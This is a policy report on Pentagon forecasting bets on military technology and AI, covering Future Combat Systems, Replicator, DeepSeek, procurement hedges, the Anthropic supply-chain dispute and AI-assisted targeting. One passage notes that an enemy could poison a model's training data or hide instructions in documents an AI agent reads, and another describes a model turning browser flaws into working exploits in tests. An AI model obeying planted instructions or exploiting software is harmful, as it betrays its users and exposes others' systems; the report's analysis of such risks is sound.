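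The vehicles were to weigh 19 tons, less than a third as much as an Abrams tank, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. With such thin armor, crews would survive only by finding and hitting the enemy first. The plan relied on information replacing armor, which required a network that nobody had built.

Drawing on years of GAO audits, Francis (2009) told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Acquisitions* that only 40% of the critical technologies for the Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) were close to maturity when development began in 2003. Pentagon policy required all of them to be mature, but the Army thought it could finish the rest in three years. Its software estimate grew from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million. The vehicles grew to 29 tons, and the Army had to give up on transporting them by C-130. Two separate radio and network programs that FCS relied on also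 ran late.

By March 2009, the Army expected to pay a total of $159 billion for Future Combat Systems, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). It had used about 60% of its development money, but the most expensive development work was still ahead. Four critical technologies remained below the minimum standard after at least six years of work. Congress would have had to provide more than $50 billion by the 2013 decision to start production.

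Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) program, and the Pentagon ended the whole program in June. He doubted the vehicles' design and thought it did not reflect what soldiers had learned about roadside bombs and close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army had therefore misjudged the next war as well as the technology. The Congressional Research Service (2018) puts spending on FCS at $18.1 billion. GAO later put it at $21 billion and said the program had delivered few new capabilities.

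The Army did hedge its bet on Future Combat Systems (FCS). It created interim brigades, which later received the wheeled Stryker vehicle, partly to reduce the risk that FCS would fail. It also kept its Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and began passing finished FCS equipment to existing units. But it had no similar hedge for its doctrine, unit designs and training, which it had based for about ten years on the expectation that FCS would work.

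### Replicator, 2023 to 2025

The Pentagon's next major bet on autonomous systems was smaller and faster. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, launched Replicator to counter China's advantage in numbers. The Department of Defense (2024) described the goal as delivering "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems to military units by August 2025. The systems had to be "attritable," meaning cheap enough to lose in combat. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon allocated about $500 million for the program in fiscal 2024.

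The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official who said that units had received only hundreds of drones by the deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, gave a more favorable verdict in Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025). He said that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left in mid-2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The exact number delivered is classified, so outsiders can't tell how far the program missed its target, and some members of Congress also had trouble getting information.

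The Washington Times (2025) reports that supporters consider Replicator a success because it changed how the Pentagon buys new technology. That may be true, but officials had set a deadline for a different goal. Responsible Statecraft, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes glitches and trouble integrating the systems. Replicator bought drones that companies could already build, including the Switchblade 600, so the failed forecast was mostly about production and integration. A military AI plan could miss its deadline in the same way, even if the models were good enough at the start.

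Replicator's shortfall did fairly little harm. The program bought several kinds of drone, so one faulty design could not ruin it, and the Pentagon did not retire an older force to make room for them. If the remaining drones arrived a year late, the Pentagon would have lost some time but still received the equipment.

### When planners expected too little

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb sooner than American intelligence had forecast. In July 1948 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of central intelligence, told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950 but would most probably need until mid-1953. Truman was holding down military spending while the United States relied on its atomic monopoly to offset the larger Soviet army. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, almost a year before the earliest forecast date and nearly four years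 before the most likely one. American analysts had underestimated Soviet access to uranium and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned.

The United States did have one hedge, which was Air Force flights with filters that could catch radioactive dust. On September 3, one of the aircraft picked up debris from the test. The flights couldn't prevent the surprise, but without them Washington might have gone on planning around a monopoly it had lost. Even so, not everyone who needed the news got it. On September 20 the CIA issued another estimate with the old dates of 1950 and 1953.

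In October 1973, Egypt surprised Israel with the Sagger, a Soviet missile that one soldier could steer into a tank from up to three kilometers away. Egypt had bought large numbers of the missile, and Israeli intelligence had described it to the army before the war. But Israel's tanks had won so quickly in 1967 that its armored brigades relied on them, with little infantry or artillery in support. In the first days of the war, Egyptian infantry with Saggers and shorter-range rockets stopped Israeli tank attacks and inflicted heavy losses.

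Some observers concluded that the tank was obsolete, which was also a poor forecast. Later studies attributed only a minority of Israel's tank losses to guided missiles. Israeli crews learned within days to watch for a launch, swerve and fire at the operator, and commanders brought infantry and artillery back alongside the tanks. They could do this quickly because Israel still had both, an accidental hedge like the surplus translators in Washington.

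In 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Army began developing a new crewed scout helicopter. It canceled the helicopter in February 2024, after spending about $2 billion, saying the war in Ukraine had shown how much drones and other sensors had changed reconnaissance. By then Ukraine aimed to build a million small drones in a year, many costing a few hundred dollars each. The Washington Times reported in November 2024 that the Pentagon's Replicator program would help supply small drones to company-level Army units.

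Protection against enemy drones took longer. The Army had cut much of its short-range air defense after the Cold War because it expected the Air Force to control the sky. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon announced a second phase of Replicator, for defense against drones, in September 2024 and its first purchase under that phase in January 2026, almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Other programs had bought some defenses in the meantime, but cheap drones can change much faster than the systems designed to stop them.

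#### DeepSeek, January 2025

American policy on Chinese AI relied on a lead in advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, and the government restricted chip sales to China the next month. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the US AI commission, estimated that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in AI.

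On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1, and it reported that the final training run of the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

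DeepSeek's cost figure made the surprise look larger than it was, because it left out research, staff and earlier experiments. R1 also did not show that export controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington did not ban those chips until a year after the rules came out. DeepSeek's founder said that the shortage of advanced chips was his main difficulty. But a lead of a few months is a poor basis for a plan that needs a lead of several years. Export controls gave Washington a way to slow China down, but it had no public plan for strong Chinese models that anyone could download.

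#### The cyber jump of spring 2026

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth treated a model's public release as the moment when the Pentagon needed to acquire it. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

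In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, so these were not complete attacks on an ordinary user's computer. Even so, the ability went from nearly useless to dependable between one model and the next, and a planner watching average scores would probably have missed the change.

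The main hedge was Anthropic's decision to give the model first to selected companies and organizations that could repair the flaws. The government responded later. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a June executive order had called for voluntary government reviews of such models before wider release. Another company or country might not have given defenders early access.

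### Bets that paid off

Polaris, the first American missile that a submarine could launch from under water, succeeded despite having many of the features that ruined FCS. In 1956 no warhead was light enough for the missile the Navy wanted. The physicist Edward Teller predicted that the weapons laboratories could build one by the early 1960s, and the Navy designed the missile around his forecast. The Navy also needed a new solid-fuel rocket and a way for a submarine to know its exact position after weeks at sea. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Washington moved the target date from 1963 to 1960. The first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960.

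The Navy had made the bet easier to win. It paid competing teams to work on the hardest parts and accepted a first missile with a range of about 1,200 nautical miles instead of 1,500. The shipyard made the first submarine by cutting an attack boat already under construction in two and inserting a missile section. Bombers remained the main deterrent in the meantime. Haste still led to a flaw in the early warheads. Engineers later found that a safety device could jam, and a large share of the warheads might have failed to explode.

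Stealth aircraft began with a much smaller commitment. In 1976 DARPA and the Air Force paid Lockheed to build two small test aircraft with flat surfaces that would scatter radar waves. Lockheed took the engines, flight controls and other parts from existing aircraft, so the shape was the main thing left to prove. Both aircraft crashed, but by then they had shown that the shape worked. The Air Force had an operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, in 1983. But the Navy's stealthy A-12 attack aircraft became overweight, late and expensive, and the Pentagon canceled it in January 1991 before any had flown.

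GAO's audits are better evidence than a handful of famous cases because they cover many programs at once. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) covered 62 weapon systems worth more than $950 billion in total. Only 16% had fully mature technologies when development began. GAO considers a technology fully mature, roughly, when a prototype has been shown to work in realistic conditions.

| GAO report | Programs assessed | Cost growth, immature technologies | Cost growth, mature technologies |
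|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 52 | 34.9% | 4.8% |
| 2007 | 62 | 32.3% | 2.6% |

On GAO's 2007 figures, a development program initially estimated at $10 billion would run over by about $3.2 billion if it began with immature technologies and by about $260 million if it began with mature ones. GAO's 2006 report only partly confirms this, because it covers many of the same programs. GAO also chose large and controversial programs, including Future Combat Systems (FCS). Ambitious programs tend to be harder in other ways too, so immature technology probably did not cause the whole difference.

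The comparison measures cost, not whether the weapon was worth having. Polaris would have failed GAO's test when it began. GAO says the Pentagon can still pursue an immature technology by developing it separately and starting the weapon program once it works, as happened with stealth. This is cheaper but usually slower, so the argument for breaking the rule depends on how much the country would lose by waiting. After Sputnik, the Navy had a strong argument, but many programs break the rule without one. GAO found in 2026 that seven of the eight programs it examined on the Pentagon's fast route still had immature technologies, and the Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

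### Why some bets failed and others survived

The table compares the bets on new technology and adds the space shuttle, which the Air Force was to use for its satellites.

| Bet | Date set by leaders | Unproven parts needed together | Old system kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | No | Few | Yes | Failed at low cost |
| Strategic Computing | No | Many, but useful separately | Yes | Main goals more than a decade late |
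| Future Combat Systems | Yes | Many | Yes | Canceled after about $20 billion |
| Replicator | Yes | Few | Yes | Hundreds on time, more on order |
| Polaris | Yes | Several, with alternatives | Yes | On patrol in four years |
| F-117 | No | One | Yes | Operational in seven years |
| Shuttle for military satellites | Yes | Several | Partly | Launches halted in 1986 |

Political deadlines became dangerous when managers could not give anything up to meet them. Polaris had such a deadline, but the Navy could accept a shorter range and still have a useful missile. When FCS vehicles became too heavy for the C-130, the Army lost much of the reason for building light vehicles. GAO found that the Army had handed much of the program's management to Boeing partly because it could not meet the chief of staff's timeline in its usual way. Hicks's deadline for Replicator did less harm because a drone delivered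 late is still useful.

Needing several unproven parts at once is a problem even when each forecast is fair. Suppose a planner schedules every part for the date by which it is as likely as not to be ready. If there are n parts and their delays are independent, the chance that all of them are ready on that date is

(1/2)^n

If a system needs four parts and each has an even, independent chance of being on time, the chance that all four are on time is 1 in 16. Real delays are not independent, but the system still has to wait for its slowest part. The vehicles in the Army's Future Combat Systems (FCS) program needed the network, and the network needed two radio programs that other offices ran. The three applications in DARPA's Strategic Computing program also shared many parts, but speech recognition could succeed when the vehicle did not. An AI plan that needs a better model, a secure network,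 new sensors and retrained staff has the same weakness as FCS, even if the forecast for the model is right.

Retiring an old system too early can turn a delay in its replacement into a loss of capability. In the early 1980s the U.S. government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the shuttle and stop buying other large rockets. The Air Force worried about relying on one vehicle, and in 1985 it won permission, over NASA's objections, to buy ten more rockets. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 and one of the remaining Titan rockets exploded in April, leaving the country with very few ways to launch heavy satellites. The Air Force was right to hedge, but it underestimated how long the replacement would take, and the first of the new rockets did not fly until 1989.

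Warnings had little effect when nobody had to act on them. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) said that the Army still knew less about FCS than it should have known before development began in 2003. GAO can advise, but it cannot stop a program. According to Francis, the defense secretary's office did not actively oversee FCS until about its last two years. DefenceTalk's *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS* (2009) shows Army generals still disputing the auditors' findings less than three weeks before Gates acted. Defense News' *30 Years* notes that the program had no way to periodically re-examine its key assumptions, and quotes a RAND study that called the Army's concepts "monolithic and without alternatives."

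Congress eventually responded to the warning with a 2006 law that required the defense secretary to review FCS in 2009 and decide whether to continue, restructure or end it. Gates acted shortly before that review was due. The review may not have been his reason, since he was cutting several programs at the time, but it meant that the Army would soon have had to defend its assumptions to a defense secretary who could end the program.

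### Where AI differs

DARPA had to create much of the computing technology that its 1983 plan needed. Private companies now fund most frontier AI, so the Pentagon could stop buying models without stopping progress. An overoptimistic forecast should therefore lead to less money wasted on basic research than in the case of machine translation. The larger losses would come from networks, vehicles and units built around an AI ability that never arrived. Private control also makes surprise harder to manage, because a company decides when an ability becomes available and to whom, as Mythos Preview showed.

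Technological leads are also shorter in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union took four years to repeat the American atomic test, and had to build mines, reactors and factories first. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model in four months, then released its own model for free. American planners learned of the 1949 Soviet test within days and still had years before the Soviet Union built a large arsenal, but a rival could put a new software capability to wide use in weeks.

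Being able to change software quickly helps the defender too. DARPA described a radar that lost all its targets when four aircraft approached together and suddenly split up. Programmers back home found a fix, and the military fielded it within days. The military could replace a poor AI model almost as fast, whereas redesigning a tank of the wrong weight takes years. But software was also one of the slow parts of FCS, because its 114 million lines of code had to make many unfinished machines work together. Changing a model is quick only when the interfaces, data and tests around it can stay the same.

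GAO's maturity test also needs some adjustment for AI. A radar that works when a program begins will probably still be in use when it ends, but an AI model will be several generations out of date by then. A program that waited for the final model to mature would never start. Planners can instead treat the models available on the program's first day as the mature technology, and ask whether the system would be worth buying if nothing better arrived. The military would then have a system that did its job even if AI progress stalled, and it would gain from any improvement.

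## What a wrong forecast does to procurement

Asking whether a system is worth buying with today's AI works well for a single program, but the Pentagon is buying many things at once, and a wrong forecast would affect each differently. The Pentagon can drop a model subscription within a year. A data center outlasts several generations of the chips inside it, and retired aircraft seldom return to service.

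### What the Pentagon has asked for

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 44% more than Congress provided for 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets aside $102.5 billion of this for AI and autonomy.

| Purpose | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|
| Drones, and defenses against them | $53.6 billion |
| Computing infrastructure for AI | $46.0 billion |
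| "AI-enabled deterrence," with details classified | $2.4 billion |
| Extra money for Hegseth's leading AI projects | $0.5 billion |

The sums for 2026 were much smaller. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which it made a separate budget category for the first time, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. Congress's final spending bill added $3.7 billion for early-stage research on AI and several other technologies, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026). The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator, would get the largest increase. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts its 2026 budget at $225.9 million and the 2027 request at $54.6 billion, about 240 times as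 much.

Nearly all of this money depended on a forecast about Congress. The Pentagon requested the $102.5 billion as one-time funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a bet, and by November the Pentagon seemed to be losing it. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported on November 23 that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, thought Congress had run out of time for one. Congress had not yet settled the regular 2027 budget either.

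The Senate's draft would save a small part of the plan. *Defense, 2027*, from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group. With the $1 billion in the Pentagon's regular request, the group would get about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted, still about 18 times its 2026 budget. The Pentagon also wanted $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal," probably part of the infrastructure money, but the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows no regular funding for it. An AI program can therefore fail for lack of money even when the AI forecast behind it is right.

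### What a stall would strand

Of the planned purchases, computing capacity looks the most exposed to a plateau, though only part of it is at risk. The Pentagon wants a government-owned system to replace the chip clusters its offices bought piecemeal. It would include a central core for training models, regional centers near the main military commands, and computers in containers for units in the field. If models stopped improving, the Pentagon would have less reason to train larger ones, and the training core could stand partly idle. Units would still need computing to run existing models, and their chips might stay useful for longer because no new model would require better ones. The loss would be much larger if AI stalled while still too unreliable for the planned jobs, because few people would use the regional centers either.

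The Pentagon can shift some of the risk of a wrong forecast to private companies. It is leasing land on military bases to companies that build data centers, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right': Lawmakers sound the alarm on sneaky Pentagon move* (2026). The Army also asked industry for ideas on data centers and other projects and received 200 proposals, according to Myers's *The Army wants to build a better data center* (2026). If demand for AI fell, the companies' investors would lose money first. But they might also refuse to finish a half-built center, especially after the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. House appropriators want closer scrutiny of these projects, according to Picon's *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (2026).

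Data systems are a safer purchase. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's main analytics platform split, with one part supplying data to AI agents and another helping the department pass a financial audit, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The Pentagon has just failed its ninth audit, so it would need better financial data even if AI never improved again.

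About half of the drone money would also keep its value if AI progress stalled. The Pentagon asked for $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, which would protect more than 250 sites from weapons that enemies already have. Another $13.5 billion is for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers that could carry ordinary supplies.

The $16.9 billion for buying the drones is riskier, because its value depends partly on a separate $4.5 billion for software that lets many drones work together. If that software never became reliable, each drone would need its own operator. If the Pentagon had bought 10,000 drones and expected one operator to direct ten of them, it would need 10,000 operators instead of 1,000. The drones would still fly, but the Pentagon would lose the savings in people that justified buying so many.

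Retired platforms leave gaps that are harder to fill. In its 2027 request, the Pentagon proposed to cut or end funding for the E-7A radar aircraft and for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The total request rose by 44%, so these cuts probably reflect priorities more than a need to find money for AI. The E-7A still illustrates the danger, because the same request included $7.7 billion for satellites that would track moving aircraft. If the Pentagon gave up the E-7A and the satellites came late, nothing would fully cover the gap.

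Congress may prevent this. Insinna (2026) reported in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* that House appropriators put the radar aircraft back in their bill after Pentagon leaders signaled that they meant to continue the program. The House committee also added Black Hawks, and the Senate draft has $360 million for more Chinooks. Members of Congress often have local reasons to protect a production line, but their additions still hedge against late replacements. They also take money from newer systems, including those that would be needed if AI advanced faster than expected.

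AI suppliers could go out of business before their technology fails. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands buy most of their AI software from operating accounts, which also pay for training and maintenance. The war with Iran drained those accounts in 2026, and the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request had no dedicated money for AI software. Defense technology companies receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract spending, although most of them rely on government contracts to repay their investors. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells such software and would gain from the funding he wants, but his argument that the operating accounts are a weak source of funding is plausible. A stall in AI progress would make the problem worse, because investors would leave just as commanders were deciding that flying hours mattered more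 than a planning tool that had stopped improving.

### What a surprise would overtake

A surprise does the most damage where the Pentagon has fixed its requirements in advance. For example, a specification written in 2027 might call for a jammer that breaks the radio link between an enemy drone and its pilot. If rivals' drones no longer needed a pilot by 2029, the contractor could deliver exactly what it had promised and the jammer would still be useless against them.

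Slow approval also delays software. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper published by the Naval Postgraduate School, compares how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy AI. Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authorization to operate, a security approval that routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. The Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, so a model cleared for office networks can't automatically be used by units in the field.

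This delay matters more the faster AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that has waited six months for approval can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest model can. After a 30-day wait, it could handle tasks 84% as long.

Officials can also approve a system that works well but is easy to attack. An enemy might corrupt its training data, or hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. Courtney points out that the military's manual for testing AI is separate from the new security rules that Congress ordered, so a system could pass its operational tests without anyone trying to trick it. A surprise jump in AI progress would make this problem worse, since a rival with better AI could search for such weaknesses faster than the Pentagon's testers.

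The models can also be copied. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that distillation, or training on a better model's answers, is eroding the lead that American forces rely on. He cites Stanford's *AI Index*, in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one popular leaderboard shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. That leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence about military work. He also cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that reproduced some of a stronger model's behavior for $600. That figure excludes the far larger amount Meta had already spent training the model the team started from.

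Copying is still a serious problem for a military that relies on public models, because both sides start from the same release date. Suppose a rival needs four months to make a good copy and the Pentagon needs six to approve the original. The rival's forces could then be using the copy two months before American units had the original, unless the rival's own approvals were just as slow.

Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI companies and arrange exclusive access to important new models before their public release. This would help with both delays, since officials could finish their checks before anyone could start copying the models. But companies would have to put off sales, and they and the Pentagon would have to trust each other.

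### What the 30-day rule costs

Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models is a hedge against falling behind the best publicly available AI. It would be a big change. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

The rule makes heavy demands on testers. If four companies each release four models a year that the Pentagon wants, testers have 16 approvals to complete a year. If each approval takes six months, they have eight under way at any time, and a model's successor appears before testers finish approving the model. If each takes 15 days, they usually have one or none under way. Officials can reach the faster pace by building a better process or by checking less. Hegseth's board for removing barriers can waive requirements one case at a time without fixing the process.

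Courtney proposes three levels of review, depending on the risk. Chatbots and other office tools would go through automated tests in 72 hours. If one service had already approved a tool for work such as logistics or intelligence analysis, the others would review it within 15 days. Weapons and targeting systems would still need the full evaluation. At present, a service can ignore another's test results entirely. If the Air Force had a model that predicts engine faults and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would have to start over.

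This is a sensible way to reserve scarce testers for the systems that could kill someone by mistake. However, the 30-day rule can't apply evenly, because the third level will often take longer than a month. Courtney gives no cost estimates and calls that a limitation. The services would have to staff a joint approval board and agree on common labels for their data, which would take money and people from other work.

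Besides running the tests, engineers have to check every program that depends on the model, because a new one may format its answers differently or refuse requests that the old one accepted. A unit in combat may reasonably prefer an older model whose mistakes it knows.

### When a part can be swapped

Modular design protects the buyer against a wider range of failures, since it helps when a supplier goes bankrupt as well as when a model becomes outdated. The Pentagon pays for this protection before any failure occurs. Holland & Knight expects companies to worry that opening their interfaces to competitors will expose trade secrets. Some will presumably charge more or decline to bid.

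Owning a replaceable part is not enough if the contract restricts its use. Courtney notes that many AI contracts use commercial licenses, which may limit a product to a particular program or group of users. The January rules apply to new contracts, so lawyers may have to review the old ones individually before one service can reuse another's software. Programs also need money for replacements, and from fiscal 2028 each group of related programs has to set aside an "Innovation Insertion Increment" for such upgrades. If Congress or the services cut that fund, programs will still have the interfaces but less money to use them.

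Neither hedge helps much when the gap is in hardware. A drone can use a better model only if its processor can run it and its camera can capture what the model needs to recognize. If a rival learned to find submarines, no software update would make the submarines quieter. Nor would replacing the model give a clumsy robot better hands if AI progress stalled. Cutting approval from six months to one matters a great deal for a planning tool but hardly at all for a ship, because the five months saved are about 3% of the 12 years that an average major program takes to deliver.

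For hardware, the buyer has to leave room for upgrades, such as spare electrical power or an empty equipment bay. This adds weight and cost to every vehicle, including those that never get one.

### Five years or one

Shorter contracts are a cheaper hedge than spare hardware, and their value is easier to calculate. Suppose the Pentagon can buy an AI service for five years at $100 million a year, or renew it yearly at $115 million. After the second year, the service may no longer be able to do the job. With the five-year contract, the Pentagon would have to keep paying for the old service and spend another $300 million on a replacement. With yearly renewal, it could switch to the replacement and still pay $115 million a year.

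| | Service stays useful | Service is obsolete after year two |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract | $500 million | $800 million |
| Yearly renewal | $575 million | $575 million |

If p is the chance of obsolescence, the two choices cost the same when

500 + 300p = 575

which gives p = 25%. Above that, yearly renewal is cheaper on average. A 25% chance over two years is about 13% a year.

The threshold depends on the contract terms. If the Pentagon could cancel the long contract and recover $150 million, obsolescence would cost $150 million more than planned, and the threshold would rise to 50%. If the supplier could raise the yearly price to $130 million from the third year, renewal would cost $620 million and the threshold would be 40%.

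The 25% is the chance that the service stops being good enough for its purpose, which the release of a better model doesn't by itself cause. A tool that sorts maintenance requests might serve well for five years while frontier models improve greatly, but one that defends networks against AI-assisted attackers could be obsolete within months. The chance probably exceeds 25% for most access to frontier models and is much lower for buildings and power lines, so the Pentagon should sign short contracts for model access and long ones for infrastructure.

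In their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, Senate appropriators support multiyear contracts where appropriate but warn against them for programs with immature designs. They write that without enough money in the regular budget, such contracts tie up a growing share of it and make it harder to respond to unforeseen needs. They were thinking mainly of missiles, whose designs change far more slowly than AI models. They also want steady orders so that companies will invest in production. Renewing contracts yearly hedges against surprises in AI progress, but it makes orders less certain and so worsens suppliers' financing problem if progress stalls.

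### Losing access

A unit can lose its AI without any change in what AI can do. This is a separate risk from a plateau or a surprise, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how it can happen.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and restricted both its own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

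According to Press Rundown, the Pentagon concluded that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk. A commander who depends on a model has good reason to worry about a supplier that wants to limit its use. Anthropic called the designation arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) explains the company's objection that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also warned that officials could use the same power against any contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

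The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. In the latest ruling, on September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a security risk covered by the law, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that it probably would.

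Whoever is right, the dispute shows the danger of relying on one supplier. In NSPM-11, signed during the dispute, President Trump criticized earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors," as Small Wars Journal reported. He also barred companies from disabling or changing, without government approval, an AI system that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. That protects units from a supplier's decision but not from the government's own. The Pentagon itself restricted Claude, and the same memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to administration policy, as Crowell & Moring (2026) notes.

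A second supplier protects the Pentagon less than it would if suppliers dropped out independently of each other. If two suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of dropping out during a contract, the Pentagon would lose both only 1% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and companies with similar safety policies might all object to the same future request.

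The second supplier also has to be ready. If its model still needed a security approval when the first became unavailable, units could wait three to six months for a replacement, so the Pentagon has to pay to test and connect a model it may never use. It must also know which systems use the first model. A contractor may have built Claude or a rival model into a product without the Pentagon's buyers realizing it. Courtney wants every AI product to come with a list of the models and data inside it, mainly to speed up approvals. Officials could also use these lists to check which systems a ban would disable before imposing it.

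## What a wrong forecast does to doctrine, forces and training

A government can ban an AI model faster than its forces can stop relying on it. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump declared an end to federal use of Anthropic's tools and within hours launched a major air attack on Iran that used them. Staff had presumably planned the attack with those tools and had no time to replan it without them.

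Doctrine is a military's agreed way of fighting. It lets a tank company and the artillery behind it act together without first discussing who does what. Officers write it down in manuals, and it then shapes training courses, promotions and the layout of headquarters. A military that abandons a doctrine has to change all of these, and by then few people may remember the one it replaced.

In the 1950s, the US Army expected to fight the next European war with nuclear weapons, so from 1957 it reorganized each infantry division into five dispersed "battle groups". Commanders found the groups hard to control and too weak for an ordinary war. The Army began replacing the design in 1962 and finished in 1964. It could recover that quickly partly because many of its officers had learned to fight in the Second World War or Korea. An army that had used AI to fight for twenty years would have few officers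 left who had learned to fight without it.

### How AI is entering American doctrine

In his January memo for the Department of War, Hegseth told commanders to build AI into military planning and into "tactics, techniques and procedures," the detailed instructions for how units do a job. He gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name someone responsible for developing AI together with ways of fighting. The secretary of the Air Force passed the order down in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which tells leaders that carrying it out "is not optional."

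Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy now face a budget review. This gives commanders a reason to put AI into every exercise, including those that would otherwise test whether a unit can manage without it. A commander could still argue that an exercise meets the requirement if the AI is switched off halfway through, because comparing the two halves would show what the AI adds.

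The projects have lagged behind the orders. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's leading projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

In the war with Iran, however, American forces were already using AI to fight. The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, gathers intelligence in one place and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

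O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still striking American forces in the region almost nine months after the first attack. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory." If he is right, American doctrine depends on the mistaken assumption that striking more targets sooner will win, and better AI can't correct that.

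Evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate is also lacking. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the system's early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased. But the United States loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017 and attacked more often, so AI may not have caused the increase.

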